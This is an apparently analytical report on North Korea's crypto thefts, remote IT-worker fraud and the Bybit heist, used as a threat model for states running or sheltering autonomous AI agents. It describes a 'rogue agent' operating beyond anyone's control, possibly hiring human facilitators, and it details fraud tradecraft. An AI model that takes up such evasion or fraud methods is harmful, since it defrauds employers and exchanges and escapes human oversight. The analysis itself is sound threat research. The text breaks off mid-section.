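# North Korea's state-run cybercrime and IT-worker schemes as a model for exploiting autonomous AI agents

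## North Korea's cyber program and three things it could do with autonomous agents

North Korea, formally the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), runs a cyber program that has to earn money as well as carry out espionage and sabotage. Its hackers steal cryptocurrency, and its IT workers take remote technology jobs at foreign companies under false identities and pass most of their pay to the state. Both activities breach United Nations sanctions, and the governments that track them say the proceeds help to pay for nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. China, Russia and Iran also have capable hackers, but Newsday reported in October 2025 that North Korea differs from them in how much of its cyber capability it uses to fund its government.

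North Korea is under sanctions and already relies partly on illicit online income, which makes it a useful test case for how a state might exploit autonomous AI agents. Its hackers and IT workers do most of their work at a keyboard, and AI systems can now do a growing share of such work unattended. North Korea could run these agents itself, take over agents it comes across, or protect an agent it does not control.

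An *autonomous agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human direction between steps. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent to fix a fault in an app, go to lunch, and come back to a repaired and tested program. A *rogue agent* is an autonomous agent that keeps operating although nobody with authority over it can direct it or switch it off. Suppose someone sets an agent to trade cryptocurrency from a rented server, lets it pay the rent from its profits, and dies without telling anyone the password or the name of the hosting company. If the agent keeps trading, it is rogue even though it has done nothing malicious, because the term refers to control and not to motives. An agent that robs an exchange on a North Korean officer's orders is not rogue, because the officer can still direct it.

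A state could do three things with such agents:

- To *adopt* is to run autonomous agents oneself, under one's own command, as a small firm does when it sets an agent to answer customers' emails.
- To *copy* is to take the model, code or methods of an agent found elsewhere and run one's own version. A hobbyist who downloads a stranger's trading agent and starts it up with a new wallet has copied it.
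- To *shelter* is knowingly to let an agent one does not command operate from servers, accounts or companies under one's protection. A hosting company shelters an agent if it learns that the program on one of its machines answers to nobody, and goes on taking the rent.

Copying an agent has much the same result as adopting one, because the state ends up commanding a working agent, but the original agent gains nothing from being copied. Sheltering is different because the state would be protecting an agent that does not take the state's orders. How likely each course is depends a good deal on how the program commands its people, how badly the regime needs the money and how much risk it tolerates. There is evidence on all three.

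### Who runs what

The fullest public description of the program is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments that reports on breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea. The MSMT says the program is close to China's and Russia's in sophistication, and calls the country "aggressive and highly risk-acceptant". The units sit under the State Affairs Commission, the army's General Staff and the ruling Workers' Party, and their lines of command sometimes overlap. One member government thinks the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, probably keeps a direct line to the hacking units for major operations.

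North Korea's most capable hackers belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its main foreign intelligence agency. Probably the largest share of them work in the Bureau's 110 Research Institute, which concentrates on making money and has at least four groups. Temp.Hermit broke into Sony Pictures in 2014, stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and has been linked to the WannaCry malware outbreak of 2017. Citrine Sleet has hidden malware in a fake cryptocurrency trading application. TraderTraitor and CryptoCore both grew out of a team that the Bureau formed in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency. TraderTraitor took about $2.58 billion of the $2.84 billion in thefts that the MSMT attributes to North Korea between January 2024 and September 2025.

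People often credit all of this, and much else, to the "Lazarus Group". The name is loose because outsiders group hackers by what they can observe, such as shared malware, methods and targets, and regroup them as they learn more. Researchers used to track TraderTraitor and CryptoCore as one group, under the names APT38 and Bluenoroff, and TraderTraitor is also called Jade Sleet and UNC4899. People have also used "Lazarus" for units from other parts of the Bureau. The MSMT uses it only for the four groups of the 110 Research Institute. That sense is more useful because the other units work for different offices and mostly on different things.

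The most important of those others is the 63 Research Center, home of the espionage group Kimsuky. Kimsuky sends deceptive emails to South Korean and American officials, journalists and foreign policy researchers to get access to their private documents and correspondence. Its sister group Konni has spied mainly on Russian government targets since at least 2012, and in the past several years has also started going after money. The Bureau's Office 970 runs Andariel, which steals weapons-related technology and has also held American hospitals to ransom.

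IT workers come from a wider spread of institutions, several of which build or sell weapons. The MSMT traced teams to these bodies, among others:

| Body | Main role | IT-worker units or companies |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions Industry Department | Oversees nuclear and missile development | 313 General Bureau, which has the largest number of IT-worker companies; 75 Guidance Bureau; the foreign affairs bureau of the Second Academy of Natural Sciences |
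| Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry | Manages the nuclear weapons program day to day | Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation |
| Ministry of National Defense | Armed forces | Bureau 53, itself an arms dealer; Bureau 61, which controls the Chinyong company |
| Office 39 of the Workers' Party | Raises and manages money for the leadership | Kyonghung Information Technology Exchange Company |
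| Ministry of State Security | Political police | Former staff of the Pyongyang Information Technology Bureau, transferred in 2023 |
| Ministry of Public Security | Police | Amnokgang Technology Development Corporation |

IT workers and hackers are less separate than they appear in such a table. The Bureau's own 722 Liaison Office does freelance IT jobs alongside hacking, and the MSMT finds that the two groups increasingly share methods and goals. It attributes ten of the 40 cryptocurrency thefts on its list to IT workers, though these were small and totaled about $23 million.

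Some of the names have since changed. North Korea first mentioned a "General Reconnaissance Information Bureau" in September 2025, and South Korea's unification ministry presumed that the old Bureau had expanded its intelligence work, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (2025). A single unnamed source told Daily NK, a news outlet with informants inside North Korea, that the new agency combines satellite, cyber, signals and human intelligence. Daily NK also reported in *North Korea’s new spy agency name* that the Ministry of State Security has become the State Information Bureau. The MSMT was still using the older names in October 2025.

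Korean news outlets reported in March 2025 that Kim had ordered a new hacking laboratory, Research Center 227, under the Reconnaissance General Bureau. Daily NK described its focus as AI-powered hacking. If that is right, the regime has already decided in principle to adopt AI tools, though ordering research does not mean it has a fleet of working agents.

Any account of how the program's structure would affect its use of autonomous agents is inference. Because so many bodies earn money through their own companies, adoption would not have to wait for a national decision. One bureau, or one team manager, could start using agents, and others could copy whatever made money. Sheltering an agent looks harder to start at a low level, because some official would have to answer to superiors for an agent that no unit commands.

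### From bank theft to cryptocurrency

North Korean hackers stole from banks before they turned to cryptocurrency exchanges. The 2016 Bangladesh theft was the best known of a series of attacks on financial institutions and on SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send each other payment instructions. These successes encouraged the Reconnaissance General Bureau to set up its specialist cryptocurrency team, and the hackers shifted their focus away from banks around 2017. North Korea's economy was getting worse and sanctions were tightening, while the cryptocurrency industry was growing fast with little regulation and immature security.

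The sanctions had been building up since North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. By December 2017 the UN Security Council had passed ten resolutions in response to six nuclear tests and repeated missile launches, as the MSMT described in its first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025). The resolutions forbid North Korea to export arms, and they freeze the assets of the bodies behind its weapons programs and restrict their access to banks. In 2017 the Council also barred member states from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory and gave the states until December 2019 to send home those already doing so.

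All ten resolutions are still legally binding, but the income never stopped. In *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the MSMT estimated that labourers abroad, most of them in China, earned the government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. Weapons sales to Russia have brought in much more. Cybercrime is therefore not a last resort. The regime steals on a large scale even when other money is coming in, so better relations with Moscow or Beijing are no reason to expect it to lose interest in agents that could help it steal more, though this too is an inference.

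### How much the thefts bring in

According to the MSMT, North Korea stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, about 50% more than in 2023. From January to September 2025 it stole at least $1.65 billion, most of it in a single theft from the exchange Bybit. Both figures are minimums because they exclude thefts that the member governments could not attribute to North Korea with high certainty. The US State Department later alleged a further $400 million in thefts, bringing the 2025 total to more than $2 billion (O'Kane, 2026, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*).

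The latest estimate for 2026 comes from TRM Labs, which sells cryptocurrency-tracing tools to police, regulators and businesses. In *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, dated October 30, the company estimated that North Korea had stolen $7.4 billion so far that year and $12.8 billion since 2017, across 100 incidents. It estimated that North Korea took 85 percent of the value of all cryptocurrency that hackers stole worldwide in 2026. Chainalysis, another tracing firm, put the share at nearly 89 percent, according to Lee (2026), in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*.

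These totals depend heavily on a few large thefts. The theft from the exchange Binance at the end of October accounts for about $6.36 billion of the 2026 figure. Without it, the year's total would be roughly $1 billion, a little under the MSMT's figure for 2024. Five thefts make up $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion in TRM Labs' count. Projecting the annual totals forward in a straight line would therefore be a poor way to forecast next year's. The state also doesn't get to spend everything its hackers take. After the Binance theft, cryptocurrency issuers and others froze nearly $2.7 billion.

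The MSMT estimates that cryptocurrency theft supplied about one third of North Korea's foreign currency revenue in 2024. That share was smaller than in 2023 because earnings from Russia had grown faster than the thefts. The estimate is based on the coins' value when they were stolen, before any laundering losses, so the true share of usable income was lower.

Taken literally, a third implies a total foreign income of around $3.6 billion in 2024. But Lee cites an estimate of $22 billion in income from supporting Russia's war since 2022, which is hard to reconcile with that total unless most of the Russian money arrived after 2024. "About one third" is probably best read as a large share of foreign income in a year without a theft on the scale of Bybit or Binance. By the figures in the same article, the Binance haul alone equals 22 percent of North Korea's 2025 gross domestic product, so a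 single successful theft can bring in more than years of ordinary trade.

### How outsiders know, and how well

Until 2024 the main public record came from a panel of experts that the Security Council created in 2009. It published 20 reports. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, and the panel disbanded the following month. The MSMT holds that Russia wanted to avoid scrutiny because it had been taking North Korean arms since the autumn of 2023 and the panel had begun to investigate. The governments making that charge are Russia's opponents, but the timing supports it. The Council's sanctions committee lost its investigators but still operates. It amended one entry on its list as recently as November 13, 2026, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

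The MSMT has tried to fill the gap from outside the UN since October 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, they urged the Council to bring the old panel back. Neither China nor Russia takes part. The team draws on its governments' intelligence, security companies and open sources, and says it checks its material against several of them. Even so, many of its most specific claims, such as which bureau controls which front company, are sourced only to "MSMT Participating State information", which readers cannot check.

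The theft totals are better supported, because stolen coins move across public ledgers that rival firms can examine. But agreement among the published totals is weaker evidence than it appears, because Chainalysis and the security firm Mandiant helped produce the MSMT's figures.

The Binance case shows how public attribution works. The theft took place on or about October 29, 2026, and two days later the FBI declared North Korea responsible (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The same day, President Donald Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea." The FBI named TraderTraitor and published a list of the cryptocurrency addresses that held the stolen funds so that exchanges could block them (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Anyone can follow coins out of those addresses, but the addresses alone do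 not identify who controls them. For that, outsiders have to rely on investigators' evidence about malware, methods and infrastructure, some of it secret.

North Korea denies the charge. Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister and a senior party official, dismissed the FBI's finding as "a trite provocation" (Kim and Kim, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*, Associated Press, 2026). She accused Washington of trying to paint her country as a "cyber criminal state" (Xinhua, *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist*, 2026). In September, state media had called the MSMT a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*, 2026). These denials are weak evidence either way, because North Korea has mostly denied its part in earlier attacks too, including the intrusions for which American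 prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in 2018.

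## The remote IT-worker scheme

North Korea's IT workers bring in wages every month, while its largest cryptocurrency thefts are rare. The scheme depends on companies that hire programmers without ever meeting them. Most of the workers are in China, and the rest are in North Korea, Russia, Laos and a few other countries. According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), no other country runs a national effort to get teams of its people into Western companies by fraud.

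Much of the scheme's work happens at a keyboard, but some of it requires a human face, a street address or a bank account in somebody's name. Those parts would be the hardest to delegate to an autonomous agent.

### One job from start to finish

The MSMT divides the scheme into three phases: establishing a persona, applying for work and receiving the money. An invented worker, whose methods all come from real cases, shows how the phases fit together. The worker lives in a Chinese city near the North Korean border and wants a remote job as a web developer at an American retailer.

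The worker first creates a persona to get past recruiters and website checks. The name and address might belong to a real American, while the work history is invented and the profile picture is a computer-generated face. An online service supplies a temporary phone number, so the worker can pass text-message checks without registering a SIM card. One email account can serve many personas, because some mail systems ignore dots or tags added to the address. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes internet traffic through a server elsewhere, hides the worker's location. Other services sell fake identity documents for websites that require them. One team in China pasted its members' portraits onto pictures of Chinese identity cards, then looked up the cards' real owners on LinkedIn and copied their careers.

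The worker could instead buy or rent an account that a real person has already verified. Ukrainian brokers offer a standard package of verified accounts on freelance-work sites, LinkedIn, Payoneer and PayPal for $120 to $160 on average. Since 2023, North Koreans appear to have used Ukrainian identities more than those of any other country except the United States and China. The MSMT suggests that the North Koreans expect Western companies to be sympathetic to Ukrainians since Russia's invasion.

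Workers often need more than one persona. The security firm Mandiant told the MSMT about a worker who ran at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States in late 2024 and used some as references for others.

The worker can then apply to the retailer directly, and will prefer remote posts with light background checks. Workers can also use freelance sites such as Upwork and Freelancer, where finishing small projects helps them win bigger ones. There they try to move clients onto private messaging apps early, and disguise the apps' names to get past the sites' filters ("t3l3gm" for Telegram). The FBI found that some workers pay freelancers in South Asia or West Africa to apply by hand to as many openings as they can in a given period, or to sit the interviews. Workers who do their own interviews may use a script. The MSMT describes files, accidentally exposed on a code-sharing site,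 that contained model answers to common interview questions.

These methods can win senior jobs as well as junior ones. In 2022 a North Korean became a senior leader at an American start-up and commissioned up to $250,000 of work on its behalf, some of it from other North Koreans. Alger (2026) reports in *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* that in August 2026 the FBI was investigating how a federal agency came to hire a North Korean.

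If the retailer makes an offer, it will usually want to post a laptop to the new employee's home. The worker gives the address of a facilitator in the United States, who plugs the laptop in and leaves it online. The worker then operates it from China, using remote-desktop software or a small device that relays the keyboard, screen and mouse over the internet. The retailer's security staff see the laptop connecting from a home in the United States.

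The salary goes into an account at a bank or a service such as PayPal, Payoneer or Wise. The account may be held by a facilitator or opened in a stolen name. The money quickly moves on to people in other countries who have no obvious connection to the job. Payment companies have shut down many such accounts, which delays or blocks the wages, so workers are probably turning more to cryptocurrency. They seem to keep conversions below about $5,000 to $6,000 a day to limit the risk. They have also set up at least two front companies in the United States since 2024. Workers in China used one to win contracts with a Serbian company and collect the payments at an American bank.

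### Facilitators and laptop farms

Facilitators supply what workers abroad cannot produce alone, and some serve many workers. Oleksandr Didenko, based in Ukraine, ran laptop farms and created fake accounts for at least 300 North Koreans. After Polish authorities arrested him in 2024, some of those workers lost jobs at at least two American companies because they could no longer access their laptops. Other facilitators do a lot for very few clients. One in Argentina maintained more than 20 Payoneer accounts for two workers, paid the named account holders, and handled the security questions and document checks.

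A laptop farm is a home or office where a facilitator keeps employers' laptops running so that people elsewhere can operate them. Christina Chapman ran one in Arizona from October 2020 to October 2023. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), Chapman helped North Koreans use 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies. The employers included a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and one of the five biggest television networks. The workers also tried to get jobs at two government agencies, mostly without success.

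Chapman attached notes to the laptops recording the company and false employee each one belonged to, and shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, several of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Some wages arrived as payroll checks, which Chapman forged in the names of the supposed employees. Others went by direct deposit into Chapman's accounts and then overseas. Much of the income was reported to the tax authorities under the names of the real people whose identities the workers used. Investigators searched the house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops.

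The scheme brought in over $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison and ordered a payment of $176,850, about 1 percent of that revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Chapman had charged the North Koreans the same amount.

Other facilitators have taken a larger share. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a network that Kejia Wang managed from New Jersey. Its members hosted hundreds of laptops from more than 100 companies and set up shell companies to receive the workers' pay. The network earned North Korea more than $5 million, and six American facilitators, including Wang, received nearly $700,000, or roughly 14 percent. Someone overseas used one of the jobs to steal export-controlled technical data from a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered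 equipment.

The FBI reports that the workers now keep more laptop farms with fewer machines at each, so that one raid does less damage. The seizures fit this, though the comparison is rough because the counts cover different kinds of equipment. Chapman's house alone held more than 90 laptops. In the Wang case, searches of eight locations in October 2024 turned up more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. In September 2026, agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and other devices, fewer than five per home on average (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*).

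Small laptop farms cost little to replace. In Ukraine, self-described business trainers teach people to earn "passive income" by renting out laptops to "Chinese" clients, and assure them that this is legal. On the trainers' price lists, a laptop, a mobile router, a SIM card and a set of identity documents cost about $150 at most in total. In the United States, the IT workers look for people under financial stress and advertise simple gigs on job boards. They now also pay people to do the fingerprinting and urine tests that some employers require of new staff.

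### Pay, quotas and the missing workers

Each team has a manager who has to make sure its members meet their quotas. According to the MSMT, each worker's quota is at least $10,000 a month, and high earners can bring in up to $100,000. One manager in Russia set individual targets from $3,500 to $100,000.

According to the MSMT, workers have to hand about half of their income to the organization that runs their team, and usually at least another 5 to 10 percent to the government. Superiors, partners and others also take shares, which leaves some workers with as little as 5 to 10 percent. In those cases, the superiors, partners and others might receive 30 to 40 percent in total. The FBI estimates that the government receives 85 to 90 percent of the revenue, which is compatible with the MSMT's account if most of the superiors' and partners' shares also end up with the state.

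The MSMT estimates that the workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before. It counts 1,000 to 2,000 workers abroad and 450 to 1,200 in North Korea, or 1,450 to 3,200 in total. If each earned $10,000 a month, the total would be only $174 million to $384 million a year. The table shows how much each worker would have to earn to reach the official figures. Its last row uses an older estimate of 4,000 workers.

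| Number of workers | Yearly total at $10,000 a month each | Monthly income per worker if the total was $350 million | Monthly income per worker if the total was $800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,450 (MSMT, low) | $174 million | $20,100 | $46,000 |
| 3,200 (MSMT, high) | $384 million | $9,100 | $20,800 |
| 4,000 (older estimate) | $480 million | $7,300 | $16,700 |

Pairing the low revenue figure with the low headcount, or the high with the high, gives about $20,000 a month per worker, twice the minimum quota. That gap disappears if revenue was near the bottom of its range and headcount near the top. But the US Treasury put 2024 revenue at nearly $800 million, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. At that revenue, even 3,200 workers would have averaged more than $20,000 a month each.

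An average that high is hard to reconcile with other evidence about the workers' pay. The Justice Department says individual workers have earned up to $300,000 a year, or $25,000 a month, and presents this as exceptional. The analysis site 38 North, in *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report*, takes the MSMT to mean that workers typically earn $3,500 to $10,000 a month. One team in Laos received about $40,000 to $100,000 a month in its payment accounts in 2023 and 2024. The MSMT names seven people linked to that team, so they probably averaged less than $15,000 each even in good months, unless the team had other accounts. At the low end, a contract to send 25 workers to a company in Vladivostok promised average pay of at least $1,200 a month.

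Many workers hold several jobs at once, which could account for some of the difference. One in Laos was working for at least three American companies in June 2024. Subcontracting also helps, since a worker can hire freelancers to do a job for a fraction of the salary and then take on another. But the jobs in the court cases brought in less than one might expect:

- Chapman's workers earned about $55,000 per company, and Wang's about $50,000.
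- In October 2026, prosecutors charged two Americans with helping North Koreans to earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies, or roughly $43,000 each.
- A group of cases from November 2025 involved more than 136 companies but only $2.2 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes*. That is about $16,000 each.

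These figures are totals for the whole time a company employed the worker or workers, not yearly salaries. To make $240,000 a year, a worker would need four or five jobs every year that paid as much as the average one in Chapman's scheme, or 15 like those in the November cases. Prosecutors can count only the money they trace, so the true figures may be higher.

The dates also don't quite match, because the revenue is for 2024 and the headcount is for early 2025. During 2024, China repeatedly sent home groups of North Koreans that included IT workers, so more IT workers may have been earning during the year than were left at the end of it.

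Undercounting is probably the main explanation, though this is an inference. The MSMT calls its own headcounts conservative. One member government thought there might have been 4,000 workers in 2021, and a UN panel estimated in 2023 that 3,000 to 10,000 were abroad. SecurityWeek has reported an estimate of about 4,000 workers earning $250 million to $600 million a year, or $5,200 to $12,500 a month each, which fits a $10,000 quota well. If North Korea has one or two thousand more workers than the MSMT can confirm, extraordinary earners aren't needed to explain the official revenue range.

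### After the employer finds out

Dismissed workers used to recommend another of their personas to the same company, hoping to be rehired. Since late October 2024, according to Mandiant's analysis for the MSMT, they have resorted to extortion more often and targeted larger organizations. They threaten to publish a former employer's source code and other confidential data, or to give it to a competitor. The MSMT suggests that these workers may suspect the company has discovered their real identities, in which case it would not knowingly hire any of their personas.

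The workers often have the data long before they are dismissed. The FBI says that most of them have to record their screens so that supervisors can check their daily work. The recordings capture anything from the employer's systems that appears on screen, and they are stored on the worker's own device, where the employer can't access them. They can therefore be used for blackmail even if nobody planned to steal data.

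In an announcement that Greig quotes, the FBI describes workers hiring people in the United States to go to victim companies, or to the homes of laptop-farm operators, to intimidate them. Workers have also threatened violence to try to keep Americans in the scheme, so a facilitator who wants to stop may be afraid to.

IT workers at cryptocurrency companies can steal cryptocurrency as well as data. HR Dive reported that American authorities had charged four North Koreans with stealing more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two companies, one of them a blockchain research firm in Atlanta. 38 North says the MSMT documented workers' probable part in other thefts, including those from the online game Munchables and the exchange BTCTurk. But it argues that the MSMT treats IT workers too much as an extension of the hackers, when many may be there mainly to earn wages. It cites the Munchables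 thieves' difficulty moving what they had stolen, which suggests they were programmers rather than trained hackers.

### What software could do alone

The following claims about what autonomous agents could do in such a scheme are inferences from the tasks described above, not reports of known North Korean use.

| Task | Could an agent do it alone? | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Finding openings and sending applications | Yes | Accounts on job sites |
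| Writing to recruiters, clients and colleagues | Yes | A consistent record of what each persona has said |
| Writing and testing code | Mostly | Access to the employer's systems |
| Interviews and meetings on video | Sometimes | A person on camera when the employer checks carefully |
| Identity checks | Rarely | Convincing documents, and a person for fingerprints or urine tests |
| Receiving and connecting a laptop | No | A street address and someone to plug the machine in |
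| Opening and keeping bank accounts | Rarely | A named account holder who can answer the bank's questions |

The scheme could use agents without much reorganizing. A worker who subcontracts a whole job already acts as a manager, keeping the persona, the laptop and the bank account while a freelancer in Pakistan or Nigeria writes the code. An agent could replace the freelancer, and the employer would see no difference as long as the work was good.

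Facilitators would then become the main limit on growth. If agents let one worker hold twenty jobs instead of three, that worker would need many more identities, laptops and accounts, each of which would give investigators another chance to find the scheme. North Korea could afford to pay facilitators much more, since those in the two court cases took between 1 and 14 percent of the revenue.

A rogue agent looking for paid work would face the same obstacles, and it might be able to hire the same facilitators. Many of them know their clients only through messages and a false story, such as being a Chinese programmer who needs an American address. They would have little reason to suspect that a client was an AI system if it paid on time in cryptocurrency.

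## The Bybit theft of February 2025

On February 21, 2025, TraderTraitor stole about $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time. By the MSMT's estimates, the amount was roughly two to four times what all of North Korea's IT workers earned in 2024.

The hackers broke into the laptop of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, a separate company whose website Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. They then altered the website so that the staff approved the theft themselves. The security firm Sygnia found no sign that anyone had compromised Bybit's own systems, and DL News reported that a second firm, Verichains, reached the same conclusions.

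### How Bybit guarded its coins

Anyone with a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend its coins, and nobody can reverse a transfer once the network has recorded it. Exchanges therefore keep most of their coins in cold wallets, which are offline except when funds are moving. They keep a smaller amount in a hot wallet, which stays online to pay customers' withdrawals, and staff refill it from a cold wallet when it runs low. The theft happened during one of these refills, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

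Bybit's cold wallet also required multi-signature approval. Every transfer needed three signatures, so a thief who stole one key or bribed one employee could not move the funds. One authorized person would propose a transfer on the Safe{Wallet} website and sign it, and the others would see it listed as pending and sign in turn. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that once a transaction had three valid signatures, anyone could submit it to the blockchain. The wallet was a *smart contract*, a program stored on the blockchain, which checked the signatures and then carried out the signed instruction.

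The signers kept their keys on hardware wallets, small devices that sign messages without revealing the key. But the website prepared the messages, and the signers relied on it to understand what each one meant.

### Nineteen days in February

On February 2, someone registered a web domain with a name suggesting stock prices. Two days later, a Safe{Wallet} developer, one of very few employees with high-level access, downloaded a programming project disguised as a stock-investment simulator. The project connected the developer's Mac to that domain. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports these findings from Safe{Wallet}'s investigation with the security firm Mandiant.

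It isn't certain how the hackers persuaded the developer to download the project. The MSMT thinks they probably posed as recruiters and sent malicious code as a pre-employment test. Mandiant pointed to an earlier case in which TraderTraitor used a slightly different trick, asking a developer for help with a faulty project. The hackers later deleted their malware, which removed some of the evidence, though Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack* reasonably asks why the developer couldn't confirm what had happened.

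From February 5, the hackers used the laptop to enter Safe{Wallet}'s account at Amazon Web Services, the cloud service that hosted the website's code. The account required a second login check on top of a password. The hackers tried to register their own device for these checks and failed, so they hijacked the developer's session tokens, temporary passes that spare a user from logging in again for every action. The developer had to repeat the login check every 12 hours, so the hackers could work only when the developer was working, according to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*.

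The hackers spent about 12 days studying the account. *ByBit Billion Dollar Hack Smart Contracts Forensics Timeline* (Fang and Werlau, 2025) reports that they put a small smart contract of their own on the blockchain on February 18, three days before the theft. They also altered the website. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* dates the change to February 19, while Ledger Insights and heise online give February 17, the last day of reconnaissance in Elastic's timeline. February 19 fits slightly better, because the altered page contained the address of the hackers' contract.

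The page kept working normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved the top-up on February 21, the page replaced the real transfer with a different instruction and sent that to the signer's device. Once it had the signature, it displayed the real transfer again, so the next signer also saw a routine top-up. After the third signature, the hackers submitted the hidden instruction to the blockchain themselves.

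That instruction changed the wallet's rules, though it was made to look like a transfer of zero tokens. A Safe wallet holds its coins in one contract, which records the address of a second contract containing the rules. The signed instruction ran the hackers' contract, which replaced that address with the address of rules they had written. This gave the hackers control of the wallet, and they emptied it of 401,347 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and some related tokens. Two minutes after the fraudulent transaction, they put clean copies of the altered files back on the website, according to Sygnia's findings in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

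### Why three approvals gave no protection

Multi-signature approval works well against a thief who controls one or two signers. It failed here because all three signers relied on the same website. If each signer has a one in ten chance of missing a forged transfer and they check independently, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. If they all look at the same false screen, the second and third signers add almost no protection, so the chance stays near one in ten, or goes much higher if the screen is convincing.

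The signers had another source of information, because many hardware wallets display the message to be signed. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. They were probably less careless than that suggests. Rivas and colleagues compared how the real and forged requests would have looked and found them easy to confuse, because the underlying data was unreadable. The most important difference was a field called "operation", which showed 1 instead of 0. That difference didn't prove fraud, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type on January 14. Some hardware wallets also can't show the details at all.

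Rivas and colleagues still fault the signers for trusting the website, but they also argue that companies should plan for people signing things they can't read. They suggest a simpler wallet contract that could do only the few things Bybit needed, or an internal service that checks every transaction against fixed rules. For instance, a rule that the cold wallet may send coins only to Bybit's hot wallet would have flagged the forged instruction, whatever the website displayed.

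Bybit already had software, including AI models, to flag suspicious withdrawals by looking for unusual transaction patterns, but this transaction carried valid signatures from the right people. The software probably didn't monitor a developer's laptop at another company.

Safe{Wallet}'s part in the failure is disputed. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), which promotes the software but doesn't operate the wallet service, said outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in the smart contracts or source code. Rivas and colleagues infer at least one gap. The server that passes proposals between signers seems to have accepted signatures that didn't match the transfers they were attached to. Safe{Wallet} appears to have added a check for this since the theft, which would have made the deception harder, but hackers who controlled the page could still have changed what the signers saw.

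### Two earlier thefts through outside providers

TraderTraitor had robbed two other exchanges in a similar way in 2024, each time through a custody provider, a company that stores an exchange's keys or supplies its wallet software. Exchanges use such providers as extra security in case their own systems are compromised.

| Exchange | Date | Loss | Provider | What happened to the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
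| DMM Bitcoin, Japan | May 2024 | $308 million | Ginco | Announced in December 2024 that it would close |
| WazirX, India | July 2024 | About $235 million | Liminal Custody | Stopped normal operations after losing 45 percent of its users' assets |
| Bybit, Dubai | February 2025 | $1.46 billion | Safe{Wallet} | Covered its users' losses and stayed open |

The three thefts total about $2 billion, or roughly 70 percent of what the MSMT says North Korea stole between January 2024 and September 2025.

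The DMM Bitcoin case is the closer match. In March 2024, a hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn approached a Ginco employee and sent a malicious file as a pre-employment test, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024). About two months later, the hackers used the resulting access to tamper with DMM Bitcoin's transfer requests and took 4,502.9 bitcoin.

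The evidence on WazirX is thinner. Each transfer needed three signatures from WazirX and one from Liminal. Investigators found no evidence that the hackers had compromised the three WazirX devices, which makes a false display plausible, but security researchers have only speculated about how the hackers did it. Liminal has challenged WazirX's accusations. In a joint statement with Japan (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), the United States and South Korea blamed North Korea for the WazirX theft based on industry analysis, but Japan did not join them in doing so.

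North Korean hackers were already going through suppliers before 2024. The MSMT traces the approach to 2023, when they used another company's app to get into 3CX, which makes calling and chat software, and then hid malware in 3CX's products. It also found that at least one other North Korean group had researched ways to manipulate Safe{Wallet}'s website before the Bybit theft. TraderTraitor may therefore not have been the only team capable of planning the theft, although looking for a weakness is much easier than exploiting one.

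### The work the theft required

In the IT-worker scheme, the hardest steps to automate are the ones that need a face, a street address or a bank account. Public reports of the Bybit theft describe no such step, at least before the hackers had to launder the money. The work falls into five tasks.

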